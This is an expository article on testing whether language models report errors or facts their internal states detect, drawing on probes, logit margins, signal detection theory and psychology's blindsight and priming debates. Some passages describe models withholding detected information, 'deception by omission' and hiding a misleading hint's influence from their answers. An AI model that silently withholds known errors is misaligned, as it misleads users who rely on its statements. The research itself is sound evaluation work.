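# Testing whether language models report what they detect

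## What does it mean for a language model to detect something and not report it?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers that never appear in the output but can contain information the output leaves out. For example, these numbers may differ depending on whether a statement is true, even when the model's answer about that statement stays the same. Psychologists study a similar gap in people who respond to things they say they did not see, and several of their methods can also be used on machines. The gap matters because people judge language models largely by what the models state. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devoted part of one system card (the document that accompanies a new model) to isolated cases of "deception by omission" in its own tests.

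In a hypothetical case, a user gives a model a sales file that lists 1,310 units for the north, 1,240 for the east, 1,470 for the south and a total of 4,200. The correct total is 4,020, but somebody swapped two digits. The user asks for a short summary. The model writes that the company sold 4,200 units, with the south in the lead, and does not mention the error.

A model detects something if its internal state or behaviour differs depending on whether that thing is present or true. To test whether the model detected the wrong total, a researcher corrects the total in a second copy of the file, runs the model on both copies and compares the results. A report is what the model states in its output when someone asks about that thing. By this definition, the summary is not a report about the error, because the user never asked about errors.

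"Knows", "implicit" and "explicit" also refer to measured capacities and imply nothing about consciousness. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) defines how much a model knows a fact by how well a simple classifier can predict it from the model's internal state, and how much the model expresses the fact by how well someone could predict it from the answer. Knowledge is implicit when only the classifier or some other indirect response reveals it, and explicit when the model states it.

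### From the file to the answer

Most such models are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict the next piece of text from everything before it. The program cuts the file and the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token.

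Each layer updates the list at each position through two operations. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network transforms that information. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a running sum, called the residual stream, to which each operation adds its output. The list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, and hidden states are the earliest place to measure detection.

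Each position in the text can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the sales file the regional figures come before the total, so the position of the total is the first at which a hidden state could reflect the mismatch. The model, however, always predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that information about a text can therefore reach the answer only through the positions that come after the text. A model could register the mismatch at the total and still fail to carry that information to the position where it produces the answer.

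At the end of the stack, the program multiplies the last state by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the summary is complete.

Suppose the user then asks, "Does the file contain an arithmetic error? Answer YES or NO." The logit margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO. If the margin is −2.2 for the faulty file and −5.1 for the corrected copy, then, ignoring all other tokens, the probability of YES is about 10% for the faulty file and 0.6% for the corrected copy, so the margin reflects the error. But NO is more likely for both files. In a forced choice, where the program must pick one of the two words, it will answer NO both times if it picks the more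 likely word. The remaining place to measure is the free report, where nothing restricts the wording.

Free report and forced choice can give different results for mundane reasons. Villuri and colleagues asked models whether conclusions followed from their premises. One model with 8 billion parameters was right in 94.3% of trials under forced choice and 84.8% when it answered freely. The difference arose mostly because 113 of its 1,200 free replies contained neither YES nor NO.

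Many recent models also write out their reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning can contain signs of detection that the answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) collected 10,506 cases in which 12 such models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, keywords about the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 0.5%, they appeared in the answer but not in the reasoning. These figures are rough, because keyword matching misses paraphrases and an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning. Still, if a model wrote "the total looks off" in its reasoning about the sales file, that would be hard to explain unless it had detected something.

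### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. For the sales example, a researcher would prepare several hundred files, half of them with wrong totals, and record the hidden states as the model processes each file. The researcher would then train the probe on some of the files and test it on the rest.

The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If three faulty files get probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct files get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the faulty file scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one faulty and one correct file, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. The same calculation works for logit margins, and it needs no cut-off between "error" and "no error".

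A high AUC shows that a classifier can decode the information, but not that the model uses it for its predictions, as Ferrando and colleagues stress. Steering can test whether a direction in the hidden states affects the output. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector along that direction, for instance the one that separates faulty files from correct ones. If the model then includes a warning about the total in its summary of a correct file, the direction has some influence on what the model writes.

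The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer. It can show, for example, that YES scored higher than NO at layer 20 but lower at a later layer, though in some models it gives implausible readings.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, first by having it imitate example dialogues and then by optimising it for answers that people or other models prefer. The model can acquire habits of answering in either phase.

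### Three conditions for withholding

Withholding is one way a model can fail to report something. The model has the information, could use it in its answer, and leaves it out because of a policy of not giving it. Showing that a model is withholding requires evidence of all three.

For a model to detect an error, some internal state or response must first differ between the faulty file and its corrected copy, and that difference must concern the error itself. A classifier that only tells the token "4,200" from "4,020" doesn't show that the model has detected an error.

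A model has access to information if it can bring it into an answer under some ordinary prompt, and it can possess information without having access to it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. Yet it picked "unilateralism" out of four options in every ordering, and when the prompt added that the word begins with u, it produced the word in 20 of 20 samples, compared with none of 20 without the letter. It would be a mistake to call the 21 failures withholding, because the plain question did not bring out a word that the model could recognise and, with a small hint, write. However, the hint also narrows the search, and Xia and colleagues grant that their controls cannot fully separate retrieval from a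 guided guess.

The third condition, policy, is the hardest to show. A policy is a consistent pattern in what the model discloses. It can come from an instruction or from training, and it need not involve a plan. The evidence for a policy is that disclosure changes while the model's ability to detect stays the same. For example, the company running the service might instruct the model never to question a client's figures. If the model flags the total once someone deletes that instruction, and finds errors equally well with and without it, then it was withholding the error before.

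Withholding in this sense may be acceptable. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sets out rules for classifying answers as deceptive, and exempts a model that protects private information or openly declines to disclose something. Under those rules, withholding is deceptive only when there is evidence that the model is trying to create or preserve a false impression.

### Other explanations of the silence

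The simplest alternative is that the model detected nothing. In that case, no measure, from the hidden state to the free answer, distinguishes the faulty file from its copy. Villuri and colleagues found something close to this when a small model had to judge where an ant ended up after four to six moves on a grid. The AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe.

Alternatively, the model may register the mismatch but require stronger evidence before reporting it. The required amount of evidence is called the criterion in signal detection theory. The invented margins of −2.2 and −5.1 are consistent with this explanation, as would be a model that says nothing about a total of 4,200 but objects to one of 42,000. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which accepted all 1,200 conclusions in their logic test although half were faulty. Its margins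 still ranked valid conclusions above faulty ones with an AUC of 0.887, and changing only the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Changing the cut-off cannot help if the model's answer does not draw on the information. In that case, a probe separates the files, but the margin fails to separate them or orders them the wrong way round. Laubrock found both patterns with negated statements about which country a city lies in. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. The answers of one base model (a model before post-training) used this information only weakly, and those of another ranked false statements above true ones. Training on example dialogues corrected both problems, while the probes performed as well as before. The two base models had possession without access, at least under the prompts in the study.

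A model may also fail to report an error because of a trained default. It may answer NO to any question about errors, or write every summary in the same confident style, whatever the file contains. Experimenters can test for this by asking about correct, faulty and absurd files and checking whether the responses change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compared what eight models reported after an intervention on their internal activations with what they reported after a matched sham. No model's reports distinguished the intervention from the sham, although a linear classifier could decode the intervention from the activations of the two models that the experimenters probed directly. A constant answer, whether YES or NO, gives no information about whether the intervention took place. A default and an extreme threshold look the same in the model's words, but the margin can help distinguish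 them because under a threshold it should still change with the size of the error.

A model may also omit an error because of how the request was worded. A model asked to summarise a file has not been asked to audit it, so it may simply be doing the task. The obvious test is to ask the model an open question about the same file. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, did this with 64 invented radiology reports, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time when asked for all clinically significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The rate fell to zero in all four models when they were told to report only the nodule. In that last condition, the models were close to being instructed to withhold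 the finding. The work-up request did not forbid mentioning it, so the omissions there are better evidence of how the models interpret the scope of a task.

Finally, the knowledge may be in the measuring tool. A probe with enough training examples can learn the task itself or rely on some surface feature of the files, such as round totals. It helps to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and to give a similar classifier only the text. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing. When Villuri and colleagues let models write conclusions freely, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The risk grows when the tool is itself a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines tools that put a model's activations into words using a language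 model initially trained on another model's summaries. If such a tool reported that the sales model had noticed a wrong total, the tool might have inferred the problem itself from the information it had about the figures.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) describe an experiment very similar to the sales file case in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems and let the models continue. Probes distinguished faulty from clean contexts with an AUC above 0.98, and above 0.91 for kinds of error absent from the probe's training, which makes a surface cue less likely. The four instruction-tuned models never hedged in 258 traces each. The experiment seems to support possession well, but it provides no evidence about policy, and its support for access seems weak. When the experimenters had the model regenerate the faulty step, the probe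 fired far less often but accuracy did not improve, so the answers may never have depended on the signal that the probe read. When the prompt requested confidence ratings, the models' ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers at one end were wrong about as often as answers at the other. The lack of a hedge in a calculation is also not a denial, because a request to continue the sum is not a question about whether the earlier steps were right.

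## What does a gap between two measures prove?

In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, a probe distinguished faulty calculations from clean ones almost perfectly, while the models never expressed doubt in their answers. Psychologists have argued for decades about what follows from a result like that. In a much-discussed priming experiment that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published in 1998, a digit, the prime, appeared on a screen for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters that made it very hard to see. Participants then saw a second, clearly visible digit and decided whether it was larger or smaller than five. They were about 24 milliseconds faster when the prime was on the same side of five as the second digit. Yet other participants did little better than chance when asked about the prime itself.

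Reaction time is the indirect measure here because the task doesn't ask about the prime, and the answer to a separate question about the prime is the direct measure. In most work on language models, a probe replaces reaction time as the indirect measure, and the model's answer is the direct measure.

### Zero on the direct measure

Psychologists call it a simple dissociation when the indirect measure shows an effect and the direct measure is at zero, meaning at chance. This shows that the person processed the prime without being aware of it only if further assumptions hold. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) sets out those assumptions, using a framework that Schmidt developed with Dirk Vorberg. In this framework, $c$ is the information a person is aware of and $u$ is the information that affects behaviour without awareness. Both measures may depend on both kinds, so $D = D(c,u)$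 for the direct measure and $I = I(c,u)$ for the indirect one, and more information never lowers either. For a language model, $c$ can stand for information the model can bring into an answer, and $u$ for information it has but cannot bring into one. A sceptic holds that $u$ is zero and that both measures depend only on $c$.

An indirect effect above zero shows only that $c$, $u$ or both are above zero. A direct score of zero rules out $c$ only if the direct measure is exhaustive, meaning that it responds to every increase in $c$, however small. Schmidt compares ordinary measures to an old barometer whose needle sticks until someone knocks on the case. Similarly, the small model that accepted every conclusion in the logic test by Villuri and colleagues kept answering YES although its logit margins changed.

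A question is exhaustive only if it draws out everything the model could use in any answer, and a single question with a single wording falls far short of that. The model that failed 21 times to produce "unilateralism" wrote the word as soon as the prompt supplied its first letter. Before treating an answer as zero, a researcher should at least vary the wording, allow free replies and check the margins.

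In 1988, Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle discussed exhaustiveness together with a second requirement, that the direct measure be exclusive. Barth (2019) explains in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Sequence Learning* that an exclusive measure of awareness picks up only explicit knowledge. If implicit knowledge also raises the score, the researcher overestimates what the person is aware of and may miss a real dissociation. Forced choice seems likely to fail this requirement, since some people with brain damage guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. A model might similarly get 60% of YES/NO questions right because a weak signal shifts the margin between the two answers, yet never mention the thing in a free reply. The two requirements therefore conflict, because forced choice picks up more of the information the model has but also counts some that the model would never state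 unprompted.

Schmidt notes that a direct measure is unnecessary if only $u$ can affect the indirect measure. A probe does not meet this condition, because it picks up whatever the hidden state contains, including information about the output the model is about to produce.

### Asking both measures about the same thing

In 1986 Daniel Holender surveyed the evidence that people take in the meaning of words they cannot identify. He argued that none of the masking experiments had the controls needed to show that participants had failed to identify the stimulus when it appeared. In 1994 David Shanks and Mark St. John turned such doubts into two criteria. The information criterion, as Barth describes it, requires that the information producing the indirect effect be the same information the direct measure tests for. The sensitivity criterion requires that both measures be equally sensitive to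 that information.

Dehaene's experiment had trouble meeting the information criterion. The priming effect depended on whether the prime was above or below five, but Schmidt points out that participants in the direct tasks judged whether a digit had appeared, or whether it was a digit or a string of letters. In Barth's example from sequence learning, someone who notices that a series of screen positions never doubles back will respond faster, but will count as unaware if the experimenter asks only for the actual series.

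A probe that responds to some surface feature of the sales files fails the same criterion, because its high score and the model's NO then concern different things and so don't contradict each other. Making the two measures equally sensitive is even harder. The probe learns from hundreds of labelled files, with thousands of numbers for each, whereas the model gets one question and no examples, and can answer with only one word. The measures are also taken at different times. Barth mentions that people can forget what they learned before the awareness test begins, and a probe placed at the total likewise reads the model's state well before the model answers.

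Even a finding of zero sensitivity on the direct measure is often doubtful. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, repeated the behavioural part of Dehaene's experiment with 24 people and a better-matched direct question, whether the prime was above or below five. Participants got 54.9% right, which is clearly above chance. When the researchers kept only the first seven people and their first 112 trials, to match the size of the original direct task, the result was no longer significant, so the original zero may have been due to a small sample. This problem is easy to avoid with language models, because they can be asked many more questions. A score of 54% on two-option questions is less than one standard error above chance with 100 questions, but eight standard errors above it with 10,000.

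### Patterns that do not need a zero

Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, criticize most research on unconscious cognition for relying on simple dissociations, which depend on luck and strong assumptions. One alternative they describe is a sensitivity dissociation, in which the indirect effect is larger than the direct one and both may be above zero. An AUC of 0.85 for the probe and 0.65 for the logit margin would fit this pattern. A sensitivity dissociation requires that both measures be on the same scale, and that the direct measure be at least as sensitive to the critical feature as the indirect one. Two AUCs are on the same scale, but a trained probe and an untrained prompt are likely to violate the second condition. Putting labelled examples into the prompt would narrow the difference between them.

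A double dissociation, in which a change in conditions moves the two measures in opposite directions, requires weaker assumptions. Vorberg and colleagues had participants respond to the direction of an arrow that also masked an earlier arrow. As the interval between the arrows grew, the earlier arrow had a steadily larger effect on reaction times, but under some masking conditions participants at first became worse at identifying it. A single source of information cannot produce that result if more information never lowers either measure. The direct measure need not be exhaustive or exclusive, and it must be above zero in some conditions to be able to fall, so the argument works even for stimuli that people can partly see.

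A researcher could look for the same pattern in a model by varying the size of the error in the sales file. Suppose that, for larger errors, the probe's AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.85 while the logit margin's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the model, the question and the probe stay the same throughout, the two measures must depend on at least two sources of information. A language model's weights and instructions are the easiest things to change, but changing either alters how the model turns information into an answer, so opposite movements in the two AUCs would no longer be evidence against a single source. A drop in the number of YES answers would not rule out a single source either, because the model may have become more reluctant to say YES to any file.

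Schmidt and colleagues also describe invariance dissociations, in which one measure changes and the other stays level. Laubrock's result with negated statements looks like one, since training on example dialogues corrected the model's answers while the probes did as well as before. But the probes were already perfect or nearly so, which left little room to improve, and the training had changed the model itself. The result therefore cannot support the argument for separate sources the way a double dissociation would.

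### A small effect with a large t value

A clear indirect effect alongside a poor direct score may not be a real gap. Meyen and colleagues illustrate this with birth weights. Newborn girls weigh slightly less than boys, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time. If the same person writes down the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the two averages will clearly differ. A researcher could conclude that the written weights contain information that the guesses don't, although both are based on the same weight for each baby.

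The arithmetic is short. Suppose an error in the sales file shifts some internal score by 0.1 standard deviations, and the researcher has 5,000 faulty and 5,000 correct files. The standard error of the difference between the averages is $\sqrt{1/5000 + 1/5000} = 0.02$ standard deviations, so

$$t = \frac{0.1}{0.02} = 5.$$

Suppose a model's internal score averages 0.1 standard deviations higher on one kind of file than on another, with 5,000 files of each kind. The $t$-statistic is then 5, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a million experiments. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the best cut-off for classifying a single file is halfway between the two averages, and it classifies the file correctly with probability $\Phi(0.05) \approx 0.52$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 20,000 files of each kind, $t$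 doubles to 10 but the accuracy remains 52%. If the model also answers 52% of the questions about these files correctly, the internal score is no more accurate than the model's answers.

The remedy is to turn the indirect measure into a guess about each trial and compare the two measures' accuracies. In their replication, Meyen and colleagues guessed that the prime and the visible digit agreed whenever a participant's reaction time was below that participant's median. The 12-millisecond priming effect was highly significant ($t$ = 4.95), but these guesses were right only 54.9% of the time, the same as the participants' answers about the prime. The researchers then estimated accuracies for 15 influential studies that had claimed an indirect advantage in 44 comparisons. They found an advantage in 8 comparisons, no clear difference in 35 and the reverse in one, even though they had resolved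 doubtful choices in favour of finding an advantage. They accept that some other experiments do show a real indirect advantage. In their 2025 talk *Better evidence for unconscious priming*, Meyen and Franz recommended looking for an indirect advantage and a double dissociation together.

Probe studies that report accuracy or AUC mostly avoid this mistake, because those figures already describe individual cases. Studies that report a significant difference in average margins, or in average activation along some direction, can make it. Comparing a probe's AUC with the plain accuracy of the answers can also lead to it, because AUC uses graded scores and a YES or NO answer doesn't preserve them.

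### Choosing the cases afterwards

Several of the studies with the largest indirect advantages in that reanalysis had excluded participants who did well on the direct question. The purpose was to keep only the unaware, but the selection can create a gap on its own. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains why. Every score is part true value and part error, so a group picked for scoring at or below zero contains many people whose error happened to be negative. On another measure, with fresh errors, the same people will land closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If both scores are in standard deviations from their averages, the expected score on the other measure is

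$$z_X = r\,z_Y,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the measures.

Shanks simulated 200 participants whose scores on a performance measure and an awareness measure correlated at $r = 0.28$. The average was 101 on performance, which could be a priming effect in milliseconds, and about 0.3 on awareness, where zero was chance. The participants who scored zero or less on awareness still averaged 64 on performance. Shanks notes that models with a single underlying variable reproduce this pattern, even though it looks like strong unconscious processing.

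A researcher runs the same risk by keeping only the questions that a language model answered wrongly and testing whether a probe finds the right answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 500 two-option questions and guesses on another 500. One run will produce about 50 errors on the first half and 250 on the second. If the model is asked those 300 questions again, worded differently enough that its new errors are independent of the first ones, it will get about 45 + 125 = 170 right, or 57%. A probe that was as reliable as the model's answers on each half, but whose errors were independent of the model's first ones, would also score about 57%. The researcher could then conclude that the model knows answers it gets wrong, even though asking the model again would give the same score.

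A model that always picks the most likely token repeats its wrong answer every time it gets the same prompt, so the error looks stable even though it may depend on the wording. A safer design selects the questions with one set of wordings and then scores both the probe and the model's answers with another. Probe studies would need to test whether this selection reveals hidden knowledge on factual questions.

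Dropping the answers a respondent seems sure about causes a related problem. In an experiment that Schmidt and colleagues describe, participants identified a prime and rated how clearly they had seen it. They were right in 59.0% of the trials with the lowest rating, but in 68.8% of all trials. Even a good observer has some trials on which the evidence falls near the middle, so accuracy on those trials alone is a poor measure of how well the observer can see. Keeping only the questions on which a model's margin is close to zero would understate its ability in the same way.

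Researchers still disagree about how to handle selected cases. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin challenged Shanks's conclusion in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them. Statistical corrections exist, but Schmidt and colleagues object that these usually need strong assumptions and move the estimate of awareness away from zero, so the simple dissociation the researcher wanted to keep may no longer hold.

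### An indirect measure need not be an implicit one

Even if an indirect effect survives all this, it does not follow that the knowledge is implicit. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on Straattaal, a Dutch street language with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and other sources. In the indirect test, the model assigned each word in a list of Straattaal and standard Dutch words to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas. A score of 1 meant that every choice followed the stereotype linking Straattaal to people with a migration background, and −1 meant that every choice went against it. In the direct test, the model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it associated each variety with this group.

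Other researchers have used the word test to measure implicit bias in models, by analogy with a test that times people's key presses. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore gave the word test to 40 Dutch speakers, four times each. In 100 of the 160 tests, the participant sorted every word according to the stereotype. These participants had probably noticed the two categories and deliberately applied a rule. Psychologists call a measure implicit when an automatic process produces the response, so the word test is not implicit, at least in people. It is still indirect, because that term describes how a researcher obtains the response.

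The models' scores on the word test correlated with their ratings at 0.58 across models and instructions, even when the prompt did not name the categories. In people, the correlation between the timed test and the ratings was only 0.19. GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 on the word test and rated Straattaal 50 points higher than standard Dutch for its link to migration. When an association appears this clearly in a model's direct ratings, it is not useful to call it implicit.

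Two models look like exceptions. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.48 on the word test, while its ratings of the two varieties differed by an average of −2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is not necessarily a simple dissociation, because the average combines prompts that told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker, prompts that told it to answer as a non-speaker, and prompts that gave neither instruction. The individual differences had a standard deviation of 30 points, so strong answers in both directions may have cancelled out. The tests also differed in content, since one presented individual words and the other named the whole variety.

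Qwen3-30B's results seem even more suspicious, because it showed a significant stereotype on the word test ($t = 5.39$) while its ratings went significantly in the opposite direction. But its word score was only 0.05, or roughly 52 or 53 stereotypical choices in 100. Oldenhof and colleagues attribute the reversed ratings mainly to the prompts that told the model to answer as a speaker. Neither model gives good evidence of a stereotype it holds but does not state.

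### When the report is the better measure

Models sometimes do worse on the other measure than on report. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had models play a text game in which characters move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room. At the end of each scene, the prompt specifies who must name the contents of a container. The model can tell another player what is inside, ask someone, or pass. Telling loses half a point, and a correct answer earns the team one point. If the teammate must answer, the model should tell them what is inside only when they missed a change. A model that always told, or always passed, would be right half the time.

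Without written reasoning, the seven weakest models chose correctly in 44.0% of these scenes. When the prompt asked whether the teammate knew for certain what the container held, the models were right 86.4% of the time. Anyone who looked only at their choices would have concluded that these models could not keep track of what another player knew. Withholding cannot explain the gap, because the models gave the information when asked.

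In a further control, Ackerman replaced each scene with an explicit list of what every player knew. The more capable models chose almost perfectly. The weakest scored only 51.7%, although they answered a comprehension question about the list with almost no errors. They seem to have had trouble using what they knew to pick the right move under the rules of the game. Choosing a move demanded more than answering the question, so the two measures were not equally sensitive.

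GPT-4o Mini was an exception to the pattern of intact reports. When an object had been moved without the teammate's knowledge, it correctly named the object the teammate believed was in the container only 16% of the time, and in every error it named the real contents. The more capable models instead did poorly when they had to recognise that their own information might be out of date, answering correctly 53.2% of the time in the game and 61.5% when the prompt asked them directly. Their actions and reports mostly failed together in these cases, so the more likely explanation is that, without written reasoning, the models had not worked out what they did not know.

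## When is a silent model only applying a strict threshold?

Ackerman's models seem to have had nothing to report. But a model can also detect an error and still answer NO because the evidence falls below its threshold for answering YES. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used for about 70 years, uses one number for how well an observer tells signal from noise and another for how readily the observer says yes.

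### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Suppose an observer, human or machine, checks sales files and answers YES to those that seem to contain an error. A YES to a faulty file is a hit, and a YES to a correct file is a false alarm. Signal detection theory treats the evidence in each file as a single number. In its simplest version, the numbers for correct files follow a normal distribution, and those for faulty files follow another with the same spread but a higher average. The observer answers YES whenever the number exceeds a threshold called the criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can adjust the criterion to suit the consequences of their answers, so an auditor should say YES on weaker evidence when missing an error would have serious consequences.

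If $H$ is the share of faulty files that get a YES and $F$ the share of correct files that do, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share $p$ below it, so $z(0.5) = 0$. To derive the formulas, we measure the evidence in standard deviations from the average for correct files and put the threshold at $k$. Then $z(F) = -k$ and $z(H) = d' - k$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $d'$, the distance between the two averages. The formula for $c$ gives $k - d'/2$, which is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the averages, so a positive $c$ means a strict observer.

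An observer with 10% hits and 1% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 1.05 and a $c$ of 1.80, since $z(0.10) = -1.28$ and $z(0.01) = -2.33$. Another observer, with 70% hits and 30% false alarms, has the same $d'$ but a $c$ of zero. If half the files are faulty, the strict observer classifies 54.5% of all files correctly and the neutral one 70%, although both can tell faulty files from sound ones equally well.

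If the strict observer sees two files, one of them faulty, and has to say which one, it only has to pick the file with more evidence of an error, so its threshold no longer matters. The difference in evidence between the faulty file and the sound one has a mean of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the observer is right with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.74)$, or 77%. An observer that misses 90% of errors when giving yes/no answers about single files can therefore identify the faulty file in 77% of pairs, using the same information in both tasks.

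Sliding the criterion from strict to lax traces the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms. With a $d'$ of 1.05, the curve passes through 10% hits at 1% false alarms, 28% at 5%, 70% at 30% and 85% at 50%. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.77, the same as the accuracy in pairs. The AUC therefore measures sensitivity regardless of where the threshold lies.

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can mislead if the two distributions have different spreads. Suppose the evidence from faulty files averages 1.5 standard deviations higher and has a spread 1.67 times as large. A strict threshold could then give 31% hits and 1% false alarms, and a looser one 72% and 30%. The formula gives a $d'$ of 1.8 for the strict threshold and 1.1 for the looser one, although only the threshold has changed. Unequal spreads do occur in language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*,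 compared the probabilities that models gave to their right and wrong answers, and the scores of right answers had the larger spread in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. Collecting graded scores and plotting the whole curve of hits against false alarms avoids relying on a single threshold.

### Blindsight

Psychologists have debated this question for decades about blindsight, in which some people with damage to the primary visual cortex guess well about things they say they cannot see. The patient researchers have studied most, GY, lost nearly all of this area in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he has no vision to his right. In one experiment, a black circle flashed on his blind side during one of two time intervals. GY did well at choosing the interval but reported no awareness of the circle.

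Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that blindsight patients see consciously but poorly, and deny seeing because their criterion is strict. If so, they resemble the observer who finds 77% of the errors in pairs of files and almost none in single files.

This explanation predicts that if an observer uses the same evidence in both tasks, $d'$ in forced choice should be $\sqrt{2}$ times $d'$ in yes/no detection. A strict but steady criterion cannot produce a larger gap. *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 1997) compared the two tasks with the same stimulus and found that a patient with blindsight was significantly more sensitive in forced choice, while people with normal sight were not. The patient's advantage remained after correcting for the $\sqrt{2}$ factor, according to *The nature of blindsight*. In *Signal detection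 analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) found a similar gap in two monkeys with damage on one side, but not when the same monkeys saw faint stimuli on the healthy side.

A criterion that varies from trial to trial can lower $d'$ in a yes/no task without affecting forced choice. If the criterion's standard deviation is as large as that of the evidence, the yes/no $d'$ drops from 1.05 to $1.05/\sqrt{2} = 0.74$. Phillips explains the patient's result this way. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, object that GY showed no such gap between the tasks for moving stimuli in his blind field, which leaves unexplained why his criterion would vary only for static ones. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, had tested a patient with both kinds of target, and also found that the criterion differed between yes/no and forced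 choice.

Michel and Lau put more weight on an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness in 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. A stricter criterion for the blind side could still produce those numbers, but Michel and Lau find it implausible that one person would apply such different standards within one experiment.

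They also describe two ways for an observer to look strict. A reward for saying no can raise the threshold, or the signal can weaken while the threshold stays the same. Both produce the same yes/no answers. This ambiguity carries over to language models, even though the dispute about consciousness does not. A high $c$ could come from an instruction that made the model reluctant to report errors, or from a change that weakened its signal and left it with the same threshold.

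Persaud and colleagues also let GY bet on his answers. He bet high as often on the blind side as on the sighted side, but his bets on the blind side tracked his accuracy less well. Psychologists measure how well confidence tracks accuracy with second-order sensitivity, or meta-$d'$, which is the $d'$ that an observer with ideal insight would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If $d'$ is 1.5 and meta-$d'$ is 0.9, the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ is 0.6, so the ratings reflect only part of the evidence behind the answers.

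*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Both parts of the ratio come from the models' stated confidence, so the figures are not really comparable with human ones. The ratings were also coarse. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a logit margin when the margin is available.

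### A model that always answered YES

The clearest case of a misplaced threshold in a language model comes from a test by Villuri and colleagues, in which one model accepted all 1,200 conclusions. They used 600 logical arguments, built from 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. Each prompt contained the premises and one candidate conclusion, either the true one or a version with a single change of meaning, and asked for YES or NO.

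For this 0.6-billion-parameter model, the hit rate and the false alarm rate were both 100%. The $z$ of 100% is infinite, so researchers usually add half a response to each count and one to each total. That gives a $d'$ of zero and a $c$ of about −3.1. The zero understates what the model detected, because the AUC of 0.887 for its margins corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.7. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so every margin was on the YES side.

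The repair that raised accuracy from 50% to 81% changed only the cut-off for the margin. The researchers fitted the cut-off on 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The best cut-off was about 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only if the model gave YES nearly 19 times the probability of NO. With a $d'$ of 1.7, an ideally placed threshold should give an accuracy of $\Phi(1.7/2)$, or about 80%, so the repair achieved essentially all the accuracy the margins allowed. Putting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well, because half the conclusions were valid.

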